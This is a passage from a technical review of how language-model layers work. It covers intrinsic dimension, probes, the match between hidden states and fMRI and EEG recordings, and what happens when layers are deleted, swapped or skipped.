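The estimates were on the order of 10, far below 4,096. In four of the five models, the dimension had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also had a second peak near the final layer, but only in OLMo was it as high as the first. When the researchers shuffled the words of each corpus, the dimension stayed low at every layer. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia the peak grew during training.

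*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension of LLM representations* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the middle peak again with 100-word passages and an estimator that uses only the two nearest neighbours. The peak therefore doesn't depend on short passages or on one choice of $k$.

### What classifiers can read at the peak

To learn what the peak layers represent, Cheng and colleagues trained small neural classifiers on each layer's hidden states. Two tasks were to predict surface features of a sentence, namely its length and which of 1,000 words it contains. Accuracy on both fell as intrinsic dimension rose. Accuracy on the word task tended to recover after the peak, as it did in Rizwan and colleagues' token probe.

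Three other tasks required some grasp of grammar or meaning: detecting two swapped neighbouring words, a noun or verb replaced at random, or two clauses in the wrong order. Accuracy on these tasks reached or came close to its maximum within the dimension peak. Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also stopped improving there. OPT gives the best evidence of a real connection between dimension and accuracy, because its dimension peaks much later than in the other models and its accuracy on grammar and meaning also levels off later.

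After the peak, accuracy stayed about constant while the dimension fell. High dimension therefore seems to mark where this information first becomes accessible, and later layers can keep it accessible with a lower dimension. High dimension also doesn't mark the best layers for comparing texts. In four of the five models, the peak covers roughly 20–60% of the depth, including the layers where Rizwan and colleagues found a dip in benchmark scores.

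Models whose peak started earlier also tended to have lower next-token loss (rank correlation 0.65). Higher peaks tended to go with lower loss too, but that correlation was weaker (−0.46) and could be due to chance. Each correlation uses 15 points from only five models, so adding a sixth model could change either one considerably.

### Does the true dimension rise?

A theorem in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) casts doubt on what these estimates measure. Most components of a neural network can stretch the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor. A map with this property can't spread a line into a sheet, so the true dimension can decrease from one layer to the next but can't increase. Yet in Schulte and Rügamer's experiments, the estimates increased through the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B.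 The paper also shows that common estimators greatly underestimate the true dimension when it is high.

The theorem is less decisive for a single token because attention can bring in variation from earlier tokens. A more basic problem is that there are only countably many possible texts, so each layer has only countably many possible hidden states, each with its own probability. Under the strict definition, which uses ever smaller neighbourhoods, their dimension is zero at every layer.

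The intrinsic dimension estimate is better understood as a description of how the nearest few dozen texts in a sample of 10,000 are spaced, so an estimate of 40 doesn't mean that a layer has built 40 features. The spacing changes with depth in a similar way across models, and it depends on training and word order.

### How a layer can be both high-dimensional and compressed

Skean and colleagues call the middle layers compressed, while Cheng and colleagues call them high-dimensional. Both can be right about the same layer because they describe different sets of vectors. These studies measure intrinsic dimension across many texts, using one token from each, whereas prompt entropy is computed across the tokens of a single text, usually including the BOS vector, which has a very large norm.

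Take texts made of three tokens: BOS, an adjective and a noun. Suppose that one angle, $a$, identifies the adjective and another, $n$, identifies the noun. In an early layer, the noun's hidden state depends only on the noun. By a middle layer, attention has added the adjective:

$$h_{\text{early}} = (\cos n,\ \sin n,\ 0,\ 0), \qquad h_{\text{middle}} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(\cos n,\ \sin n,\ \cos a,\ \sin a)$$

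Both vectors have length 1. Suppose the adjective's hidden state also has length 1 in both layers, and the hidden states of all three tokens are at right angles to one another. The only other change is that the length of the BOS hidden state grows from 1 to 100.

| Layer | Length of BOS | Dimension of the last token across texts | Entropy within one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
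| Middle | 100 | 2 | 0.002 |

The dimension rises because locating the last token's hidden state now takes two angles instead of one. The entropy falls because the BOS vector has grown longer. Neither change affects the other measure, since BOS is never the last token and the noun's vector keeps its length.

The two measures can give conflicting results even for the tokens of a single text. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of each of 2,244 prompts from all 1,024 of its tokens. The dimension also peaked in the early to middle layers of Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B. A long BOS vector hardly changes the distances between the other 1,023 tokens and their neighbours.

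Within a prompt, however, shuffling the tokens raised the peak. The tokens of a coherent text share a subject, which makes their hidden states more alike, and shuffling removes some of that similarity. Shuffling lowered the peak across texts, probably because a model can extract little from scrambled words, so the hidden states of the texts' last tokens differ in fewer ways. Prompts with a higher dimension have a higher next-token loss, whereas models with a higher peak across texts tend to have a lower loss.

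### Predicting brain activity from hidden states

Brain recordings offer another way to score layers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. Twenty-two of them used an encoding model, a linear regression that predicts brain signals from a model's hidden states.

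Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, used recordings of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. They gave a decoder the same words and saved the hidden states at each layer. Because a scan takes much longer than a word, they resampled the hidden states to one vector per scan. For every voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) $v$, they then fitted

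$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} w_{v,j} \cdot h^{(\ell)}(t-j)$$

where $\hat{y}_v(t)$ is the predicted signal at scan $t$ and $h^{(\ell)}(t-j)$ is the layer's vector from $j$ scans earlier. The delays are there because blood flow responds to brain activity several seconds late. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, keeps the fit from memorising noise. The layer's score is the correlation between predicted and measured signals on stories that the regression did not see in training.

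In three sizes of OPT and in Pythia-6.9B, layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.96. Intrinsic dimension was measured on separate 20-word passages, not on the podcast stories. In OPT-1.3B, the brain-prediction score peaked at layer 17 of 24, the layer where next-token loss, measured with a tuned lens, began to fall sharply. The change was more gradual in Pythia.

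Cheng and Antonello interpret this as evidence for two phases. In the first, abstraction, a model combines words into features that go beyond the words. In the second, prediction, it narrows these features to a prediction of the next token, which lowers the dimension and makes the hidden states less like brain activity.

### Abstraction or prediction?

Some neuroscientists explain the match differently. They propose that brains and language models resemble each other because both learn by predicting what comes next. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, argue against this with six decoders and three speech models. They used the same three fMRI participants and added nine people whose brain activity researchers had recorded with electrocorticography (ECoG), which uses electrodes placed directly on the brain. The table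 gives their fMRI results:

| Model | Layers | Layer with highest dimension | Best layer for fMRI | Correlation of fMRI score with dimension | Correlation of fMRI score with next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 12 | 9 | 8 | 0.90 | −0.62 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 15 | 17 | 0.82 | −0.82 |
| OPT-13B | 40 | 25 | 29 | 0.85 | −0.83 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 12 | 12 | 0.91 | −0.39 |
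| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 0.94 | −0.27 |
| WavLM base-plus (speech) | 12 | 9 | 10 | −0.14 | 0.85 |
| WavLM large (speech) | 24 | 20 | 19 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Whisper large encoder (speech) | 32 | 30 | 32 | 0.97 | −0.98 |

In every decoder, the last layer predicts the next token best, but an earlier layer predicts brain recordings best. If better next-token prediction made a layer more brain-like, the last column would be close to −1 throughout. When the researchers put intrinsic dimension and next-token loss into one regression across all the models, a rise of one standard deviation in dimension went with a rise of 0.63 standard deviations in the fMRI score, and loss had no effect. For ECoG, the effect of dimension was 0.97, and a higher loss went with a slightly better score.

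The regression is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. Brain scores and dimension both rise and then fall across the layers, while next-token loss only falls. Almost any quantity that peaked at a similar depth would beat next-token loss. Even so, loss does about as well as dimension in the two larger OPT models.

The positions of the peaks are harder to explain as a coincidence. Both peaks come at about 60–75% of the depth in the OPT models and about 33–50% in the Pythia models. As Pythia-6.9B trained, the two peaks moved until they settled at nearly the same layer. Whisper's encoder also fits the account. Its last layer is the best one for fMRI, and that layer doesn't have to make a prediction because a separate decoder uses the encoder's output to write the transcript.

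Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello also fine-tuned WavLM base-plus to predict each participant's fMRI signals from its ninth layer. This improved the brain score, made the meanings of the spoken words easier to read from the hidden states, and raised the intrinsic dimension. When they instead trained the same layer to match the hidden states of Llama-3-8B, the brain score and the information about meaning increased, but the dimension did not. A closer match to the brain therefore doesn't require a higher dimension.

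High dimension alone doesn't make features good predictors of brain activity. Random features with a dimension above 150 reached a correlation of only about 0.04 with fMRI signals, while the best model layers exceeded 0.1 with a lower dimension. The researchers conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language. The fine-tuning supports the link between meaning and brain scores, but they fine-tuned only a speech model this way, the one whose brain scores had been unrelated to its dimension, and no decoder.

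Two studies in the review by López-Cardona and colleagues give more direct evidence that prediction isn't the whole explanation. Merlin and Toneva found that GPT-2 still matched brain activity in language areas after they controlled for individual words and for how well the model predicted the next one. Hosseini and others found that training on 100 million words gave nearly the best possible match, and that further training improved only prediction. Neither result rules out prediction as the reason the model learned these features.

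### Studies in which a different layer is best

The middle layers lose their advantage when the model has no context. *Intermediate Layers of LLMs Align Best With the Brain* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2025) used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* word by word. Five models, including Mamba, received between 1 and 640 words of context. The middle layers aligned with the recordings significantly better than both early and late layers for every context longer than one word, and their alignment kept improving as the context grew.

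Proietti and colleagues then compared hidden states computed with 5 and with 640 words of context. Of the brain activity each layer explained, the share that only the longer context could account for was largest in middle layers. In late layers, an unusually large share was explained only by the short context, which suggests that these layers lose local detail when the context is long. These results support the idea that middle layers combine information well, but they explain the layers' advantage by context range rather than dimension.

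The best layer also depends on the brain area and how the match is measured. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) compared the brain activity of eight people viewing photographs with language models' representations of written descriptions of the same photographs. In Qwen3 Embedding, hidden states predicted activity in visual areas best at layers 26 to 29, just after the last phase of high dimension. They also tested whether photographs that produced similar brain activity had descriptions with similar embeddings. On that test, layer 24 was best for areas that respond to faces and bodies, and layer 31 for areas that respond to places. Models trained to embed text did better than decoders trained only to predict it, which again suggests that representing meaning matters more than prediction.

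An October 2026 experiment found a peak near the beginning of the network. In *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) recorded one person for about 51 hours with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp. They trained decoders to match half a second of EEG to the hidden state of the word on the screen, rather than predicting brain signals from hidden states. They trained separate decoders for the input embedding and for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

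To test word recognition, they drew the candidate words from a single passage and counted how often the decoder ranked the right word in the top ten. The table gives the gain over chance, in percentage points, for the version of the decoder that receives one half-second window at a time. Passage tracking is the gain that remains when they swap the decoder's predictions among words in the same stretch of text, so that only information about the passage can contribute.

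| Llama-3.1-8B layer | Word recognition | Passage tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input embedding) | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 11.8 | not given |
| 20 | 9.7 | not given |
| 32 (last) | 7.6 | 7.2 |

A second version, which also used the EEG from earlier words, recognised words best at layer 2. Rare words were easiest to recognise from layers nearer the middle, around layer 15 in the first version and layer 8 in the second.

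These results are compatible with the fMRI studies because the tasks differ. Telling apart words from the same passage requires information about the current word, and Voita and colleagues found that this information fades with depth. The fMRI signal responds over several seconds, so it favours information that lasts longer than a word. The fMRI studies also predict the same brain signal from every layer, whereas the EEG decoder has a different target at each layer. Part of the decline may therefore occur because deeper hidden states are harder to predict. The EEG results come from only one reader, so it's unclear how far the exact layers would generalise to other people.

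### What a match with the brain can show

An encoding model is a linear probe with brain signals as its labels. A high score means that a linear map can predict some of the variation in brain activity from a layer's activations. These labels don't come from a language benchmark, so the advantage of middle layers extends beyond such benchmarks.

The score doesn't identify what the two have in common. Hidden states and brain signals depend on the same story, so any property of the story that affects both, such as its topic or how common its words are, can produce a correlation. The brain and the model could compute that property in different ways. Cheng and Antonello warn that similarity alone is a poor basis for conclusions about mechanisms in the brain.

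As with any probe, a high score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. In OPT-1.3B, next-token loss falls sharply right after the layer that best predicts fMRI responses, as expected if later layers turned abstract features into predictions. But the same curves could arise if the later layers relied on other information in the hidden states. Testing this would require removing the features that predict brain activity and measuring the change in next-token loss, which none of these brain studies did.

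## Removing, swapping and skipping layers

A hidden state can contain information that the rest of the model never uses. Suppose every layer carries the first letter of the current word in one coordinate, and all later weights multiply that coordinate by zero. A linear probe would find the letter perfectly at every depth, but erasing it would not change the output. To learn what a layer contributes, researchers must therefore alter it and measure the effect on the rest of the model.

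### Probes that learn the task

A probe can also score well because the probe itself has learned the task. To detect this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) trained each probe a second time on a control task, in which every word was given a random label that stayed the same in all contexts. In a control task for parts of speech, "dog" might be labelled an adverb everywhere it appears. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

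For example, the words "dog", "tree", "ran" and "sang" have the real labels noun, noun, verb and verb, and their random labels might be verb, noun, noun and verb. In this example, an early layer gives each word its own coordinate, while a later layer represents each word with a single number, 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs.

| Layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
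| Early | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Later | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

In the later layer, "dog" and "tree" have the same hidden state but different random labels, so the probe must get one of them wrong. The same goes for "ran" and "sang".

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent layers. A linear probe for part of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on real labels and 71.2% on random ones. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so nearly all of its accuracy could have come from memorising words. Accuracy was slightly higher at ELMo's first layer than at its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random labels, was higher at the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

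*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task, so the best approach to the control is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. This complicates comparisons between layers. The current token generally becomes harder to read with depth, which can lower control accuracy, so selectivity can rise from one layer to the next even if part of speech becomes no easier to read.

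Researchers still use such controls, adapted to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have predicted success just by decoding a hidden state's position in the text. The control therefore shuffled the labels among hidden states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed this control.

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting the direction the probe reads doesn't establish whether the model needs that information. The hidden state may hold the same information along other directions. Experiments on whole layers avoid this problem because they remove everything a layer adds.

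### Deleting and swapping single layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so the hidden state bypassed that layer unchanged. In a separate experiment, they swapped the order of two neighbouring layers. They compared each altered model with the original on ordinary text, without any training to repair the damage.

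Models with a layer deleted or swapped kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy. That range can't include changes to the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The altered model spread its probability over a great many words. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. The middle layers tolerated both deletion and swapping well.

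Swapping did less harm than deleting. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the updates of two neighbouring layers, the normal and swapped orders give

$$x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x + f_2(x) + f_1\big(x + f_2(x)\big)$$

Running two adjacent layers in either order gives a result close to $x + f_1(x) + f_2(x)$ when neither layer's update depends much on the other's. A harmless swap therefore suggests that the two layers work largely independently. It doesn't suggest that either layer can be removed, because swapping keeps both updates.

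*From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that looped language models, which run the same block of layers several times, are less robust to layer swaps than ordinary ones.

### The four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined the deletion results with other measurements from 16 models, including Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, and proposed that decoders work in four stages.

In the first stage, called detokenization, early layers join the pieces of a word or name into one representation, which would explain why the model fails without the first layer. Attention also goes mostly to nearby tokens in the early layers and spreads further back with depth. In Pythia-2.8B, one head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of long words, such as "refurbishments", to the last piece.

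In the next stage, feature engineering, the middle layers build up information about meaning. Lad and colleagues trained probes to judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions, so the information was present before the model had used it to predict the next word. This stage has the weakest support of the four. Rizwan and colleagues also probed for word senses, but found that accuracy dipped in the middle layers of Gemma 3.

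Prediction ensembling starts at about the midpoint, where many components jointly raise the probability of plausible next words. The evidence comes from individual neurons in the feed-forward networks. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix shows how the neuron changes each word's score. A "prediction neuron" strongly raises a few scores and barely affects the rest. These neurons appear around the middle and are most common at about 85% of the depth. The lens's output approaches the final prediction fastest where their number grows. To test whether they work together, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that used a group of prediction neurons were more accurate than every single-neuron probe, and occasionally more accurate than the model itself.

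The last stage is residual sharpening. "Suppression neurons", which strongly lower the scores of a few tokens, outnumber prediction neurons in the final layers, and the feed-forward networks there make larger updates. Lad and colleagues also ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks in the second half made the final predictions more certain, and repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth improved benchmark scores.

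Deleting layers distinguishes only the two ends of the network from the middle. The finer divisions are based on probes, lenses, attention patterns and neuron counts, most of which show what a layer contains or could do. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

### Effects on later layers and later tokens

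A change in the final output doesn't show which computations depended on the missing layer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this directly in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten problems from GSM8K. They ran each problem once normally and once with layer $s$ skipped. If a later layer $\ell$ normally adds the update $u_\ell$, and adds $\bar{u}_\ell$ when layer $s$ is missing, the effect of $s$ on $\ell$ is

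$$\frac{\lVert u_\ell - \bar{u}_\ell \rVert}{\lVert u_\ell \rVert}$$

A value of 0 means the later layer's update did not change, and a value of 1 means it changed by as much as its own length. The reported value is the largest over all tokens and problems, so a dependence that mattered only occasionally would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the updates made by later layers considerably, and much more than skipping one in the second half did. Yet the second-half layers mattered about as much for the model's output as the first-half layers. The second-half layers seem to adjust the prediction mostly independently of one another, which also fits Lad and colleagues' finding that adjacent layers can be swapped.

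Csordás and colleagues then skipped each layer only for the tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect only on the tokens after that point. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on these tokens, except for a few layers near the very top. They conclude that the first half gathers and combines information that later tokens can reuse, and that the second half mainly refines the prediction at the current position.

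Part of this difference follows from the architecture, because a layer can influence later tokens only through the attention of the layers above it, and the last layer has none. But a layer just past the middle still has nearly half the network above it, so the architecture alone doesn't explain why its influence on later tokens is already so small.

A related test on Llama 3.1 8B replaced one token's hidden state at one layer with an average hidden state that carried no information about the problem. On an arithmetic question, the replacement disrupted the answer when made at layers up to about the middle of the network, but had little effect at later layers. Harder problems didn't shift the computation to deeper layers, based on 20 examples at each level of difficulty.

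### Dropping deep layers while reading the prompt

If deep layers mostly serve the current prediction, a model shouldn't need them while processing a prompt, because it doesn't have to predict words that are already there. He, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *POP* by skipping the last third of the layers for every prompt token except the last, then using the full model for that token and all generated tokens.

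Later tokens still needed something to attend to at the skipped layers, so He, Fu and colleagues computed each layer's keys and values (the vectors that attention compares and averages) directly from the hidden state at the cut. They left out the layer's updates, which account for nearly all the computation, and did not retrain the model.

The table compares this with ShortGPT, which removes a quarter of the layers for all tokens, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

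| Test | Full model | Last 10 of 32 layers skipped for the prompt | ShortGPT, a quarter removed throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 68.3 | 67.4 | 65.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.7 | 77.3 | 0.4 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 68.3 | 64.6 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA (questions on several documents) | 55.7 | 53.5 | 3.8 |

ShortGPT chooses layers by cosine similarity, so the two methods don't remove the same ones. Experiments on a single model, Qwen3-VL-8B, give a cleaner comparison. The full model scored 81.5 on GSM8K. Skipping the last third of the layers while processing the prompt lowered the score to 80.2, while skipping the first third lowered it to 0.15. When the last third was skipped and those layers had no keys and values for the prompt, the score fell to 2.1, so deep layers must still be able to attend to the prompt when the model generates.

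When just one more token, the last prompt token, also skipped the deep layers, the HotpotQA score fell from 63.1 to 11.5, although GSM8K fell only to 77.3. The model predicts the first word of the answer from that token's hidden state. HotpotQA answers are usually just a few words long, so a bad first word probably ruins them, whereas the model has room to recover in a long GSM8K solution.

These results support the division between building context and making predictions, but they don't show at which layer one ends and the other begins. Skipping half the layers for the prompt still left the model with a score of 78.5 on GSM8K but reduced its HotpotQA score to 34.7. How many layers a prompt needs therefore depends on what the model must do with it.

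### Why pruning hurts generation

The harm that ordinary pruning does to generation seems to show that deep layers are needed for writing. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, found a large gap between tasks after removing eight attention blocks or eight feed-forward networks from Mistral-7B models:

| Average score | Full model | Eight attention blocks removed | Eight feed-forward networks removed |
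|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (E5-Mistral, an embedding model) | 58.9 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| Multiple choice (Mistral-7B-Instruct) | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Generation (Mistral-7B-Instruct) | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a layer barely changed the direction of the hidden state or of the vocabulary scores, but the softmax turned these small changes into large shifts in probability. A multiple-choice test compares a few options once, while generating an answer feeds each mistake back into the model. This could explain why removing layers harms generated answers more than multiple-choice results, even if the removed layers have no special function for writing text.

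The accumulation of errors is the more convincing half of this account. A softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it can't change the choice when a model picks its top word. But if a cut causes a serious mistake on 1% of tokens, a one-token answer would contain no such mistake 99% of the time, and a 200-token solution only about 13% of the time ($0.99^{200}$). Even at the top of Lad and colleagues' range, about one prediction in twenty changes, so a layer that looks dispensable on ordinary text may still matter for a long solution.

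Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on the same MMLU questions, changing only the scoring method. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the models had to generate an answer, removing middle or deep layers also caused substantial drops in score. Whether deep layers appear redundant can thus depend on the scoring method, even for a single test.

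Accumulated errors are only part of the explanation. Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and asked for only the first token of each answer to 200 simple sums. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed layers near the middle, although the model had not yet generated any tokens that could mislead it. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing layer 23 caused a jump in unbalanced parentheses in computer code but left summaries of news articles largely stable. Some layers therefore seem to matter for particular skills, and these layers differ between models.

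### How deletion can exaggerate or hide a layer's importance

It is risky to infer what a layer does from the damage caused by removing it, because the later layers then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Suppose a layer adds 5 to one coordinate on every text, and the next layer depends on that addition. The constant contains no information about the text, but removing it could wreck the output.

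Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate these two kinds of damage. Deletion, in their terms, is the loss of information about the input, and spoofing is the harm done by a misleading or unfamiliar replacement. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

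Here $M(x)$ is the normal output for text $x$, $M(x; a)$ is the output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. A constant carries no information about the particular text, so any extra damage from using zero instead of the best constant must be spoofing. In GPT-2 small, on sentences the model had to complete with the right person's name, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero for the median component. The components were attention heads and single blocks, so the percentage may differ for whole layers. Deleting a layer is the same as setting its update to zero, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls "an arbitrary value to the model", so some of the severe damage from deleting the first layer could be spoofing.

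Other layers can also compensate for the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model unfinished factual statements and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. Late feed-forward networks that normally lowered the answer's score also lowered it less.

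Suppose an attention layer adds 3 points to the score of the right word. When that layer is removed, a later layer raises its own contribution from 1 point to 2.5, so the score falls by only 1.5. Judged by that drop alone, the removed layer would seem half as important as it normally is. McGrath and colleagues found that such mismatches were common and that a layer's direct contribution agreed poorly with the drop in score after its removal, except in late layers. The model was not trained with components randomly missing, so its developers had not deliberately trained it to compensate.

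### Cosine similarity as a measure of importance

Testing the effect of removing each layer is slow, so many pruning methods, including Gromov and colleagues' angular distance, assume that a layer matters little if its output points in nearly the same direction as its input. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* proves that, for any set of distinct labelled texts, there is a decoder with perfect accuracy whose accuracy drops to zero when the layer that changes the hidden state least is removed.

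The proof relies on a small change that later layers amplify. For example, a layer might turn the hidden state (10, −0.1) into (10, 0.1). The cosine between the two states is 0.9998, so the layer appears to do almost nothing. If the next layer adds 100 times the second coordinate to that coordinate, its value becomes 10.1 with the first layer and −10.1 without it. If the model outputs "yes" when this coordinate is positive and "no" when it is negative, removing the first layer changes the output from "yes" to "no".

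Trained models can also depend on layers that barely change the direction of their input. Removing one such layer, layer 16 of OLMo, lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. In the middle layers of three models, the correlation between the change in direction and the loss of accuracy had an absolute value of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. The change in direction therefore accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in accuracy loss.

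The paper also reports that cosine similarity gave layers the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This measure is strict, since it counts a rank that is off by one as an error, and with 28 layers, random guessing would be wrong about 96.4% of the time. The share of large errors, 53.6%, is more informative.

Accuracy after deletion is a better measure, but a layer's importance isn't fixed under this measure either. OLMo lost about 41% of its accuracy on one mathematics dataset and 1% on a programming one when layer 14 was removed. A layer's importance also changed when other layers were already missing, so a ranking made by deleting one layer at a time may not predict the effect of deleting several at once.

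### The case for gradual specialisation

These objections weaken any single experiment more than the overall pattern, because the experiments have different flaws. Swapping layers doesn't remove any layer's update. Csordás and colleagues compared how skipping the same layer affected current and later tokens. In the prompt experiments, spoofing could only have added damage, so it can't explain why skipping the deep layers did so little damage. The full model might have compensated for the skipped deep layers during generation, but it couldn't compensate for the loss of the shallow ones. All three experiments suggest that much of the later computation depends on the early layers, and that later layers increasingly serve the current prediction.

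This is better evidence for a gradual change in what layers do than for four distinct stages. A model can survive the loss of a typical middle layer on ordinary text and still depend on particular attention heads there for reasoning. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) identified heads in Qwen3-8B that seemed to combine information, most of them in the middle layers. In Gemma 3 12B, removing heads chosen by the same criterion lowered reasoning accuracy more than removing heads at random.

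A comparison that altered no layers also supports a common order. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as one would expect if the larger model spread a similar sequence of computations over more layers.
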